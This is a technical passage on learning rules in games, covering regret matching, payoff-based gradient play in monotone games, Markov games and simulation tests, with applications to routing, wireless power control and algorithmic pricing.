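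Drivers who follow this rule would not keep taking road A together one day and road B together the next, because the regret for "B instead of A" is 1/3 per trip on A.

To compute regrets, players must know their own payoff function and see the others' actions. A modified version with the same guarantee needs only the payoffs the player receives. It estimates what the player would have earned by playing k, using the rounds in which they played k, reweighted by the probabilities of j and k at the time. It also adds a little random exploration that decreases over time.

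Correlated equilibria are easier to reach than Nash equilibria because they are solutions of linear inequalities, while Nash equilibria are fixed points of nonlinear maps. For n players with m actions each, the work needed to find an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium is at most of order (m·n/ε²)·log(m·n). Going from ten players to twenty slightly more than doubles this bound. Sergiu Hart has called the trade-off a law of conservation of coordination, meaning that coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

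The record of play converges, not the players' strategies. In matching pennies the only correlated equilibrium is the pair of independent coin flips, and under regret matching the overall frequencies approach it. But in Talebi's simulations, averages over a couple of hundred rounds stay far from it for long periods. The limit is also a set of distributions, so the record need not settle on any one of them. This is good enough for an engineer who cares about total traffic, but not for one who needs each driver to behave predictably tomorrow.

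Regret matching averages over the whole past, so it responds slowly to a change in the game. A constant step b remedies this by giving each round's regret weight b and letting older regrets fade. The record of play then fades in the same way, and the weak-convergence method applies to the regrets and the record together. The limit tracks one player's regrets, which do not determine how the other players behave. It is therefore a differential inclusion instead of an ODE, with a set of possible velocities, one for each way the others might play.

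Vikram Krishnamurthy, George Yin and co-authors have used weak convergence for games whose payoffs jump between several regimes at random. The limit depends on how often the jumps happen. If the probability of a jump per round is of order b, a few jumps occur per unit of ODE time, and the limit is an inclusion that also switches at random moments. If jumps are much rarer, the players have time to approach the correlated equilibria of each regime before the next jump. If jumps are much more frequent, the regimes average out, and the players learn the correlated equilibria of the averaged game, which may not be those of any single regime.

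## Extending the method to continuous actions and changing states

So far, players have chosen from a short list of actions. But some choices are continuous, such as the blade angle of a wind turbine or the share of its lorries that a haulage firm sends along each road. A player cannot keep a probability for each of infinitely many actions, so the usual solution is for it to store one current action, try small changes around it, and move in the direction that increases its payoff.

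Suppose two haulage firms use roads A and B. Firm 1 sends a share x of its lorries along A, and firm 2 a share y. A trip on A takes x + y hours. A trip on B takes 2 − x − y hours plus an extra hour, because B is longer. With the earlier conversion from costs to payoffs and M = 3, firm 1's average payoff per lorry is

u₁ = (4x + y − 2x² − 2xy)/3.

Firm 2's payoff is the same with x and y exchanged. The only equilibrium is x = y = 2/3.

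### Estimating a slope from single payoffs

Firm 1 gains by raising x whenever the slope of its payoff, (4 − 4x − 2y)/3, is positive. The firm knows neither this formula nor y, but it can experiment. Each morning it tosses a coin to get v = 1 or v = −1, sends the share x + δv along A, and uses the payoff r to update

x → x + b·g, with g = r·v/δ.

On average, g equals [u₁(x + δ) − u₁(x − δ)]/(2δ), the slope between the two shares the firm might have tried. Firm 2 also perturbs its share, but it uses an independent coin, so the effect averages out. If an action has d numbers, the player draws v uniformly from the vectors of length 1 and multiplies the estimate by d. *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games* (Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff, 2021) analyses this rule.

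At x = y = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four outcomes are equally likely:

| Share on A, firm 1 and firm 2 | Firm 1's payoff | g | g after subtracting 0.5 from the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.520 | 5.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.533 | 5.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.467 | −4.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.453 | −4.53 | 0.47 |

Both versions of the estimate average 0.33, the true slope, but the values in the third column are about fifteen times too large and often have the wrong sign. Nearly all of that noise comes from the payoff's overall level, which contains no information about the slope. The last column removes this level by subtracting 0.5, the payoff at the unperturbed shares. Measuring that payoff takes an extra round and some coordination, because both firms have to use their unperturbed shares on the same morning. If random delays affect each trip separately, the subtraction does not remove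 their noise, which is still divided by δ.

The choice of δ involves a trade-off. On average, g equals the slope in a smoothed game, where each payoff is averaged over the perturbations. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues show that the slopes of the smoothed game differ from the true ones by at most a multiple of δ. In the haulage game the difference is zero because the payoffs are quadratic. If road A jammed abruptly above a certain load, however, a firm with a large δ would react to the jam well before reaching it. Players must also stay a distance δ from the edge of their range, so they miss an equilibrium at the edge. Exploration costs each firm about 0.0067 per morning at δ = 0.1. A smaller δ reduces these problems, but the variance of g grows like 1/δ².

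For a fixed δ, the weak-convergence proof applies without change. The steps are at most b/δ in size, and the mean ODE is

dx/dt = (4 − 4x − 2y)/3,  dy/dt = (4 − 4y − 2x)/3,

with the usual projection at the edges. If a designer shrinks δ together with b, then b/δ² must also go to 0. With b = δ², the squared steps add up to something that doesn't vanish, and the limit is a random diffusion.

In practice this requires very small steps. With δ = 0.1 and b = 0.0001, the standard deviation of firm 1's share around 2/3 is about 0.037 in a linear approximation. With the subtraction and no noise in the trips, a step size of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.007.

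### Monotone games

Write G(x) for the list of all players' slopes at the profile x, each taken with respect to the player's own action. A game is monotone if

(G(x) − G(x′))·(x − x′) ≤ 0 for all profiles x and x′,

and strongly monotone if the left-hand side is at most −α|x − x′|² for some α > 0. (Papers that use costs reverse the signs.) Under the mean ODE, the squared distance between two solutions changes at twice the rate on the left. In a monotone game, solutions therefore never move apart, and in a strongly monotone game they approach each other at rate α or faster. A strongly monotone game has a single equilibrium, and every solution converges to it. No potential function is necessary.

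The haulage game is strongly monotone with α = 2/3. The two-road game is not monotone if we treat the drivers' probabilities as continuous actions, since it has two strict equilibria and solutions move apart as they approach different ones. In matching pennies the left-hand side is always zero, so the game is monotone but not strongly monotone, and solutions circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

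Strong monotonicity also solves the problem of late times. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove that the smoothed game is strongly monotone too if δ is small enough. The smoothed game's ODE then has one rest point that attracts every solution, as the Kushner–Shwartz argument requires. So as b goes to 0, the long-run distribution of play concentrates at the smoothed game's equilibrium.

The published convergence rates come from a different proof, which tracks the expected squared distance to equilibrium from round to round. Each step shrinks this distance in proportion to α and adds noise. With steps of 2/(αt), Drusvyatskiy and colleagues obtain a bound of the form

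E|x − x*|² ≤ C/(δ²t) + C′δ²,

where the constants C and C′ depend on the game. The best δ² is proportional to 1/√t, and the squared distance then also falls like 1/√t. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of the equilibrium takes about 10⁸ rounds. An earlier analysis of the same rule by Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos had given t^(−1/3), or 10¹² rounds.

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium*, prove the same 1/√t rate under a weaker condition, and a rate of 1/t for the version that subtracts the unperturbed payoff. Their condition compares each profile only with the equilibrium, G(x)·(x − x*) ≤ −ν|x − x*|², where ν is a positive constant. In one example, three players choose numbers between −1 and 2, and player i's cost is a₁a₂a₃ + aᵢ². The game isn't monotone, but it satisfies the condition at the equilibrium (0,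 0, 0). However, checking the condition requires some knowledge of the equilibrium. The 1/√t rate appears to be optimal for players who see one payoff per round, because it matches a known lower bound for a single player. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) covers players who also share linear constraints, such as a limit on the firms' total traffic on one road.

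Merely monotone games such as matching pennies need an extra term that pulls play inwards. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2019) subtracts ε(t) times the current action from each player's estimated slope. This makes the game strongly monotone, and its equilibrium approaches one of the original game's equilibria as ε(t) goes to 0. Players draw their actions from a normal distribution around a stored mean, and the means converge almost surely to a Nash equilibrium. The proof bounds the distance to the moving equilibrium with martingale arguments and does not use weak convergence.

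The theorem gives no rate, and ε(t) has to fall very slowly. In their example, ε(t) = t^(−1/27), which is still about 0.6 after a million rounds. At that value, the altered equilibrium of matching pennies is at about (0.53, 0.03) instead of (1/2, 1/2). Their conditions allow ε(t) to fall faster, but not as fast as t^(−1/6). Normal draws can also fall outside the permitted range, such as 110% of a firm's lorries on road A. The rule in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2020) keeps actions within the range and also guarantees low regret.

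Explicit convergence rates are known for zero-sum games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) converts guarantees for average strategies into guarantees for current strategies, and obtains a rate of T^(−1/5) with high probability using only payoffs. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves the rate to T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, when payoffs are linear in each player's own action. This matches the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues.

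*Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016) states that joint actions converge "weakly and in probability" to an equilibrium. This phrase can mislead because it refers to the random action in a late round, not to whole paths following an ODE.

### Sine waves instead of coin tosses

Players can also perturb their actions on a regular schedule, a method called extremum seeking. In *On The Convergence of a Nash Seeking Algorithm*, a player stores a number x̂, plays x̂ + h·sin(Ωτ + φ), and updates

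x̂ → x̂ + b·z·h·sin(Ωτ + φ)·r,

where τ is the ODE time so far, h the size of the wave and z a positive constant. A payoff that rises with the action is higher at the wave's peaks, so the product of wave and payoff is positive on average. Over a full cycle, x̂ drifts at a rate of about z·h²/2 times the slope.

Someone has to assign the players' frequencies, because they must all differ and no two may add up to a third. If two players shared a frequency, they would mistake each other's waves for their own. If the payoff contains the product of two players' actions, that product oscillates at the sum of their frequencies, and a third player with that frequency would mistake it for the effect of their own wave.

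τ advances by b per round, so the sine waves don't average out as b goes to 0 and remain in the limiting ODE. The paper uses martingale arguments to show that the process follows this ODE almost surely when steps shrink, and bounds the error for constant steps. It then analyzes the ODE separately and shows convergence to an equilibrium, but only from starting points near it.

### A player who exploits the others' exploration

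The gradient estimate is correct on average only if each player's perturbation is independent of everyone else's. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) study what happens if one player learns about another's perturbation before acting, for example through a leaky communication channel.

Suppose firm 2 finds out firm 1's coin toss v on 75% of mornings and then adds δv to its own share. Whenever firm 1 tries sending more lorries along road A, firm 2 usually does so too. Firm 1 can't separate the two effects, so it blames its own lorries for congestion that firm 2 caused, and road A seems worse than it is. Its average estimate becomes

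∂u₁/∂x + 0.75·∂u₁/∂y.

Firm 2 still estimates its own slope correctly. The rest point moves from (2/3, 2/3) to about (0.611, 0.694), which raises firm 2's payoff from 0.519 to 0.525 and lowers firm 1's to 0.514. The extra perturbation also makes the firms crowd the same road more often. This lowers firm 2's payoff by about 0.010 per morning at δ = 0.1, more than it gains from the shift, but by only 0.0009 at δ = 0.03. Deception therefore benefits firm 2 only if exploration is small.

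Tang and colleagues prove that in strongly monotone two-player games, play converges close to the shifted rest point, which they call a deceptive Nash equilibrium, as long as the deception is weak enough to preserve strong monotonicity. The convergence rate is the same as for honest learners approaching the true equilibrium. In their simulated game, two players allocated demand between two resources, and the deceiver received noisy signals 75% of the time. The deceiver's long-run cost fell by about 1.15, or 14%.

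The victim's learning looks normal, so a designer cannot detect the problem by checking that play has settled. The proof again uses a mean-square recursion, but weak convergence remains valid under deception. The process still follows its mean ODE, which is now the ODE of a different game. Deriving the ODE from a learning rule therefore requires averaging over the joint distribution of all the perturbations rather than assuming they are independent.

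Firm 2's trick does not work in every game. If road B did not take the extra hour, the equilibrium would be at (1/2, 1/2), where ∂u₁/∂y is zero and the trick has no effect. Players don't know the details that determine whether a game is immune, so changing the exploration is a safer defence. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, play returned to the true equilibrium if the victim redrew its perturbation after the leak, or secretly flipped its sign half the time. Delaying the deceiver's signal by one round also worked. Sine waves are more vulnerable because anyone who knows the frequency can reproduce the whole signal.

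### Fast estimates and slow strategies

Some rules, such as that of Leslie and Collins, update payoff estimates with a step c and strategies with a much smaller step b. If c = 0.05 and b = 0.001, one unit of the estimates' time takes 20 rounds, during which strategies move only a fiftieth as far as in one unit of their own time. As b/c goes to 0, the strategies become effectively constant on the estimates' time scale, so the estimates converge to the correct values for those strategies. On the strategies' time scale, the estimates have already converged, so one can replace them in the ODE with these values.

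For any fixed strategies, the estimates must have a single attracting rest point that changes smoothly as the strategies change. With constant step sizes, the block-averaging argument from the weak-convergence proof applies, because each block can be long enough for the estimates to settle while the strategies barely change.

For example, suppose a driver updates an estimate of road A's payoff every morning while the other driver's probability y changes by 0.1 per unit of ODE time. The estimate lags the true payoff by less than 0.001. But a driver who takes road A on only 1% of mornings updates the estimate a hundredth as often, and the lag grows to about 0.067. At y = 0.4, that is as large as road A's advantage. Two step sizes therefore help only if players keep using every action often enough.

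*Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets* (Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie, 2015) uses two time scales to learn probability distributions over an interval of actions. The fast part estimates the payoff u(a) of every action a. The slow part moves the strategy towards actions drawn from the logit rule, whose density is proportional to exp(u(a)/η) for a small constant η. In potential games with Lipschitz payoffs, the strategies converge almost surely to a set of logit equilibria, provided the sets of equilibria are isolated from each other. Payoffs need not be concave, because the logit rule uses the payoffs of all actions in the interval.

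The rule isn't fully distributed, because after each round a player must know the payoff each of its actions would have given against the others' choices. The haulage firms could work this out if they saw the traffic on both roads. The proof uses shrinking steps, and it replaces weak convergence of paths with Benaïm's dynamical-systems approach, which Perkins and colleagues extend to infinite-dimensional spaces.

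### When play changes the state

In the games so far, today's choices affect tomorrow only through what players learn. In a stochastic game, or Markov game, today's choices can also change the state. For example, if both drivers take road A one morning, they may damage its surface, which lowers the payoff from using it until somebody repairs it. The current state (road A intact or damaged) and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives a mixed strategy for each state. Players want to maximise a discounted sum of payoffs, in which a payoff one day later counts γ times as much. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 2/3 every morning gives a discounted sum of 6.67.

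Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, estimates the total value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving r and reaching state s′, the player updates

Q(s, a) → Q(s, a) + b·[r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

If several players do this at once, the environment that each is trying to learn keeps changing. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, solve this by having every player keep a fixed policy during a long phase, except for occasional random actions. During that phase, each player learns the Q-values that go with the others' fixed policies. At the end of the phase, players whose policy is nearly optimal keep it. Each of the others keeps its policy with some fixed probability and otherwise switches to a nearly optimal one.

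The chance of staying put prevents the players from switching back and forth together. If both drivers are on road A and each stays with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one moves, so they separate after two phases on average. If drivers act randomly 10% of the time, each tries the other road on about 50 mornings in a phase of 1,000.

Each player sees the state and their own actions and payoffs, and need not know that other players exist. But the players must start their phases at the same time and store a table of Q-values. Arslan and Yüksel prove that, in stochastic games that are weakly acyclic under best replies, the players are at an equilibrium with probability close to 1 in each late phase if the phases are long enough. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the policies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. Within each phase, the proof uses the convergence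 of single-player Q-learning, which follows from stochastic approximation with shrinking steps. It then compares play across phases with a finite Markov chain of best replies. The proof does not use weak convergence, because no mean ODE describes the policies.

Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, aim to learn equilibria in all stochastic games with discounted payoffs. Their online rule uses two time scales. Each player quickly estimates the value of every state for every player, and slowly adjusts their own policy. Players must observe everyone's actions and payoffs, so the rule is not uncoupled and the theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell doesn't apply to it.

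Prasad and colleagues show that the policies follow an ODE whose stable rest points are Nash equilibria. Their proof uses shrinking steps and the Kushner–Clark lemma, an almost-sure counterpart of the weak-convergence theorem. They acknowledge that the policies could converge to an unstable rest point that is not an equilibrium, the same gap as in the early work on reward-inaction. To address this, they occasionally perturb the policies and rely on simulations to show that this works. In one simulation, the rule handled a two-player game with 810,000 states. The theorem alone doesn't justify the claim that the rule converges to equilibrium in every such game.

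### Markov potential games

Players who see less need a game with more structure. A stochastic game is a Markov potential game if some function Φ of all the policies satisfies

V_i(π′) − V_i(π) = Φ(π′) − Φ(π)

whenever only player i's policy differs between π and π′, where V_i is player i's expected discounted payoff. This must hold for every starting state. The game with the damaged road qualifies if the two drivers split their total payoff equally every morning, because both then have the same expected discounted payoff, which serves as Φ.

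A game with changing states may not be a potential game overall, even if it is one in every single state. In an ordinary potential game, a part of a player's payoff that depends only on the others' actions doesn't affect that player's choices. With changing states, the player's actions influence how often each state occurs, and so how often the player receives that part of the payoff.

Research on these games has mostly assumed that players know their exact values or can sample them while everyone's policy stays fixed. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) describes an exception by Maheshwari and colleagues, in which players see only the states and their own payoffs, update Q-values quickly and policies slowly, and never pause or reset. The proof uses stochastic approximation in which different states update at different times.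 It shows convergence in the long run but gives no rate.

Etesami's own results give rates for a wider class, Markov α-potential games, in which the two sides of the equation above may differ by up to α. They bound the equilibrium gap (the most any player could gain by changing policy), averaged over the T rounds of play. If players freeze their policies while they collect samples, the average gap falls like T^(−1/4), up to logarithms. If they update after every round, and only in the state they just visited, it falls like T^(−2/15). Ignoring constants, an average gap of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds in the first case and 30 million in the second. Both bounds hold with high probability, but because they concern an average, they don't guarantee that the final policies are good.

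The bounds also contain terms that remain however long play continues. These terms grow with α, errors in the payoff estimates and the influence of one player's action on the next state. Etesami assumes that the game reaches every state regularly as long as players keep trying all their actions. The proofs combine a potential argument with probability bounds on the sampling errors, and do not use a limiting ODE.

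Road networks can come close to meeting these conditions. In the congestion games that Etesami considers, each road has its own state, which changes only with the use of that road. The permanent error then shrinks as one driver's effect on the roads' condition weakens. Etesami applies the result to job owners who see only their own delays and choose among machines whose condition varies.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had proved that players' current policies, not just their average policies, converge in zero-sum games with states when players see only payoffs and learn from a single uninterrupted run.

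## Testing a learning rule by simulation

A short simulation would have exposed several errors in the proofs discussed so far. For example, running the two-road game at two step sizes would have cast doubt on Bournez and Cohen's claim that the gap between play and the ODE solution is of order b. A designer who simulates a game also knows the whole payoff table, so they can calculate what each player would gain by switching, which the players cannot do.

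### Comparing play with the ODE

The quickest test simulates a single round many times, starting each time from the same profile, and compares the average step, divided by b, with the velocity in the ODE. At (0.6, 0.4) with b = 0.1, where the noise in x is about sixteen times the drift, measuring the average to within about 10% takes roughly 24,000 rounds. If the mismatch stays the same as the number of rounds grows, either the derivation or the program is wrong.

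The next test is to run the rule with several step sizes b and plot round k at time kb, on top of the ODE solution. In the two-road game, the ODE takes 13.9 units of time to go from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.95, 0.05). With b = 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.000625, this is 1,390, 5,560 and 22,240 mornings, and the standard deviation of x around the solution should peak at about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. If it does not shrink with b, the process is not following the ODE. The earlier rule, under which a driver has a small chance each morning of switching permanently to the road just taken, fails this test. It passes the one-round test because its average step is the same as under reward-inaction, but its plots are flat lines with one big jump, however small b is.

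Plotting individual runs, and not only their average, is important. At b = 0.1, about 21% of runs from (0.6, 0.4) head for the other equilibrium, so the average of x over all runs at time 13.9 is about 0.76. By then the ODE is at 0.95, and few runs are near 0.76.

*Distributed Learning of Equilibria in a Routing Game* (Barth, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) bounds the gap between this average and the ODE solution at time t by M·b·(e^{Λt} − 1)/(2Λ), where M bounds the second derivative of the solution. For the two-road game, this bound is about 0.06, but the actual gap is about 0.19. The proof assumes that the average velocity over runs equals the velocity at the average profile, which is false for the replicator equation because it multiplies probabilities together.

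### Counting where runs end

The next test is to run the rule many times and record the corner that each run reaches. Cohen's load-balancing game, with tasks of sizes 1, 3, 3 and 2 on two identical machines, is a good test case because it has several kinds of corner:

| Tasks on each machine | Loads | Number of corners | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 and 3, 1 | 5 and 4 | 4 | yes, strict |
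| 3, 3 and 2, 1 | 6 and 3 | 2 | yes, but not strict |
| 3, 2, 1 and 3 | 6 and 3 | 4 | no |
| 3, 3, 1 and 2 | 7 and 2 | 2 | no |
| 3, 3, 2 and 1 | 8 and 1 | 2 | no |
| all on one machine | 9 and 0 | 2 | no |

Loads of 6 and 3 can occur in or out of equilibrium, so a designer who records only the loads cannot tell whether the rule worked. The program has to check whether any task could gain by moving.

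The program also needs a stopping rule, because plain reward-inaction approaches a corner without reaching it. If player i receives r_i at the corner and still gives total probability z_i to other actions, the chance that any player ever leaves the corner is at most the sum of z_i/(b·r_i) over the players. If a run stops when this sum falls below 0.001, the program misclassifies it with probability at most 0.1%. A fixed threshold for z_i is unsafe. For example, with b = 0.001, two drivers at (0.999, 0.999) look stuck on road A but almost always leave.

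A designer can use Cohen's bound on the expected time to decide how long to run the program. If the payoff in the example is 1 minus the load divided by 9, one task updates per round and b = 0.01, the potential can fall by at most 5.5 from its value at even odds. The expected time for Σ_i a_i·Var_i, which determines how fast the potential falls, to drop to 0.1 is therefore at most 198,000 rounds.

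If none of N runs ends at a bad corner, the designer can be 95% confident that the true probability is below about 3/N, so a thousand such runs rule out only probabilities above about 0.3%. Starting the runs near the bad corners is a better test. In the two-road game with b = 0.1, more than half the runs that start from (0.99, 0.99) get stuck. With a perturbation that works, they all leave, although they may take a while.

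Runs should also start near mixed equilibria. Under plain reward-inaction the drivers leave the coin flip, but the delay before they do grows like log(1/b), so a run that ends too early looks as if it had converged there. Plotting the distance from the equilibrium on a logarithmic scale avoids this mistake. If the plot rises along a straight line, the drivers are leaving. If the distance levels off at a value proportional to √b, the equilibrium attracts them, as it does under a penalty-regulated rule with a large T.

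Rules with a slowly changing memory need longer runs. In Chasparis's *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, a player whose payoff r falls short of their aspiration level ρ multiplies the step by max(h, r + c(r − ρ)) instead of r, where h and c are positive constants. The player updates ρ with a much smaller step, for instance b². At b = 0.01, one unit of time on the scale of ρ takes 10,000 rounds, so a run of 1,390 mornings tests the rule with ρ nearly constant.

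### Changing the noise, the step sizes and the players

Replacing each payoff with a random 0 or 1 that has the same average tests the effect of noise. Under reward-inaction the ODE stays the same. At (0.6, 0.4) the variance of a step becomes 1.8 times as large, so b must be divided by 1.8 to give the same spread. If the paths approach a different curve as b shrinks, the rule depends on something other than the average payoff, such as the cube root in the earlier scaling example.

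Varying the ratio of the players' step sizes shows whether it affects which equilibrium they reach. The number of runs that end at bad corners may stay the same while the share that reaches each equilibrium changes. If a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, the designer should look for the ratio at which more runs start to end at the bad one than at the good one.

Finally, the simulation should include some players who ignore the rule. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and each driver on a road with n drivers gets 1 − n/10. If up to five drivers always take road A, the others fill the remaining places and each road still carries five drivers. If instead one driver learns by the same rule but prefers crowded roads, the game no longer has a pure equilibrium. With five drivers on each road, that driver gains by switching, and the switch gives one of the others a reason to move.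 Plain reward-inaction still eventually settles at a corner where some driver would gain by switching. Play also settles when one player deceives another, so the program should report how much each player could gain by switching as well as whether play has stopped changing.

### Routing and wireless networks

Barth and colleagues apply reward-inaction to drivers or data packets that choose routes through a network. Each player controls a fixed amount of traffic, and the payoff is 1 minus the delay on the chosen route. They prove convergence when the delay on each link is a linear function of its traffic plus a constant, but they did not simulate the game. A simulation would be most useful when delays are quadratic and players control different amounts of traffic, because they prove that no potential function of the required form exists in that case. Plotting the potential would also reveal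 a sign error in the convergence proof, which uses delays where it should use payoffs and so concludes that the potential rises when it actually falls.

In *Distributed and Adaptive Routing Based on Game Theory*, Jonglez and Gaujal trace engineers' wariness of adaptive routing to early experiments on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Routing based on measured delays became so unstable under heavy load that the network was nearly unusable. They propose a fully distributed rule for assigning whole flows of traffic to paths. *Distributed Adaptive Routing in Communication Networks* describes tests of such a rule in Mininet, software that emulates a network. The rule behaved as predicted in every scenario, although the conditions did not match the theory exactly.

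In wireless networks, a transmitter that raises its power improves its own signal but interferes more with others. Xing and Chandramouli (2008), in *Stochastic Learning Solution for Distributed Discrete Power Control Game in Wireless*, studied devices that choose from a finite list of power levels. They used an ODE to prove convergence to a stable Nash equilibrium, and compared their experimental results with those of methods that adjust power continuously. They also identified conditions under which the only equilibrium is mixed. A test of reward-inaction should include these cases, because the rule cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium.

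In the more recent *Choose Your Battles* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2025), each device instead aims for a target reward, such as a minimum signal quality, and adjusts its power using only noisy measurements of that reward. Devices occasionally broadcast one bit to signal that the targets may be out of reach on their current channels, and some then change channel. If suitable channels and powers exist, the devices meet their targets with probability 1. The proof again uses an ODE. Chandak and colleagues warn that the limits on power create undesirable equilibria at the boundary, and that noise makes it hard to predict which equilibrium the devices will reach. They simulated power control, task allocation and sensor networks.

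Reward-inaction has also been popular for sharing radio channels. In *Opportunistic spectrum access in unknown dynamic environment* (2012), Xu, Wang and colleagues proved that their channel game has an exact potential and reported high throughput and good fairness in simulations. In *Database-assisted Spectrum Access in Dynamic Networks* (2015), Xu, Xu and Anpalagan simulated eight access points that transmit only some of the time and share five channels in a square 500 metres wide, with b = 0.1. The average throughput over 200 runs was very close to the best possible.

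This result is weaker evidence for convergence than it seems. In that network even the worst equilibrium had almost the best possible throughput, so throughput hardly depends on which equilibrium the access points reach, and it may not show whether they reached one at all. Every transmission also brings a positive payoff, so the access points can get stuck at bad corners. The experiment used a single step size and did not count the corners reached, so it cannot rule this out.

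The accompanying proof has a gap. It treats average interference as an ordinal potential for average throughput, but a channel with less average interference can have lower average throughput. Suppose an access point with a signal strength of 10 and background noise of 0.1 can share one channel with an interferer of strength 1 that is always active, or another with an interferer of strength 4 that is active half the time. The first channel has less interference on average (1 against 2). But throughput, which is proportional to log₂(1 + signal/(interference + noise)), averages 3.3 on the first and 4.2 on the second. The game may still settle, which a designer could test by repeating the experiment with smaller step sizes and counting the runs in which no access point would gain by switching. *Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs* (2025) studies channels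 whose quality changes over time whether or not anyone uses them.

### Pricing algorithms

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated two firms that sell the same product and set prices by Q-learning. Each firm's cost per unit is 2, the firm with the lower price gets all the customers, and there are 100 possible prices between 0.01 and 10. If the firms played only once, both would charge about 2.03 or both about 2.13 in equilibrium. Each simulated firm always charged the price with the highest estimated value. When firms updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged, prices settled above the equilibrium. When they also updated the other estimates, using what each price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

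Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain the difference using a version with only two prices, 0.5 and 2. If both firms charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. A firm that undercuts the other earns 1.25 and leaves it with nothing, so the low price is better for each firm whatever the other charges. But suppose both firms have tried the low price together and estimate its value at 0.625, while their estimate for the high price is 1. Both then charge the high price forever, because neither learns what it would earn by undercutting alone.

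Random exploration does not always solve the problem. Banchio and Mantegazza study a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, then split equally. Keeping the money always earns a player 2 − g more than investing it. The players use Q-learning with a step size of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, and choose at random in 10% of rounds. In the simulations, they learned to keep their money only when g was low. When g was high, they invested most of the time, except for short periods when both kept their money.

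This happens because the players learn about the two actions at different speeds. While both prefer to invest, each updates the estimate for investing in 95% of rounds and the estimate for keeping in only 5%. Occasional experiments slowly raise the estimate for keeping until one player switches. The other soon follows, and the estimate for keeping falls quickly because both are now keeping their money. The estimate for investing hardly changes in this short time and still reflects the rounds when both invested, so both go back to investing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither player remembers the other's past actions or tries to punish them.

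They analyse the fluid limit, which is the same idea as the mean ODE. If the two players start with equal estimates, mutual investment can persist when the share of random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8 this exploration rate is two thirds, far more than anyone would normally use. With 10% random choices, it can persist for any g above about 1.1. At g = 1.8, Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas imply that both players prefer to invest about 99% of the time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulation to extend the analysis to players who explore at different rates.

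This prisoner's dilemma is an exact potential game and is also dominance-solvable, so the game meets the conditions for convergence, but the learning rule does not. The convergence proof for potential games assumes that players move towards actions that do well against the others' current strategies, whereas these players follow estimates that may be out of date. The weak-convergence proof also assumes that the average velocity changes continuously. Here it jumps whenever a player's two estimates cross, and the collusive rest point lies where they are equal. Banchio and Mantegazza's proof that the process follows the ODE covers only the region away from such points, and they use a differential inclusion to define the motion at those points. The link between the collusive rest point and actual play therefore rests partly on their simulations, which agree well with the predicted share of time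 spent investing.

They also prove that players learn a dominant strategy if they update all actions at the same rate and every combination of the others' actions keeps occurring. Updating every estimate after every round keeps the rates equal, but players then need to know what the actions they didn't choose would have earned. A player who sees only their own payoffs could instead divide each update by the probability of choosing that action. With the settings above, however, an action with a probability of 5% would have a step size of 1, so each new observation would replace the old estimate.

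### Claims about small step sizes

Simulations can neither prove nor strictly refute a theorem about the limit as b goes to 0, because the theorem implies nothing about any particular b. They can refute a claim about every b, such as Sastry and colleagues' claim that their algorithm never converges to a non-equilibrium point. They can also provide strong evidence against an explicit rate.

Rare failures are harder to study. If both drivers start at even odds and the step size b is 0.1, the chance that they take road A together forever is far too small to observe. But the chance is 1.8% at b = 0.9, which a few thousand runs can measure, and 0.08% at b = 0.5, which takes a few tens of thousands. If the logarithm of the probability falls in a straight line when plotted against 1/b, the designer can extend the line to smaller step sizes. This assumes that no other way of failing becomes more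 common at small b, and simulations at large b cannot test that assumption.

Comparing step sizes also helps identify why a rule fails. Noise causes the two drivers to get stuck on the same road, and the problem fades as b shrinks. The Q-learners' collusion does not fade, because it is a rest point of the limiting dynamics. With a smaller step size the cycles shrink, but the players still invest most of the time, so preventing the collusion requires a different rule.
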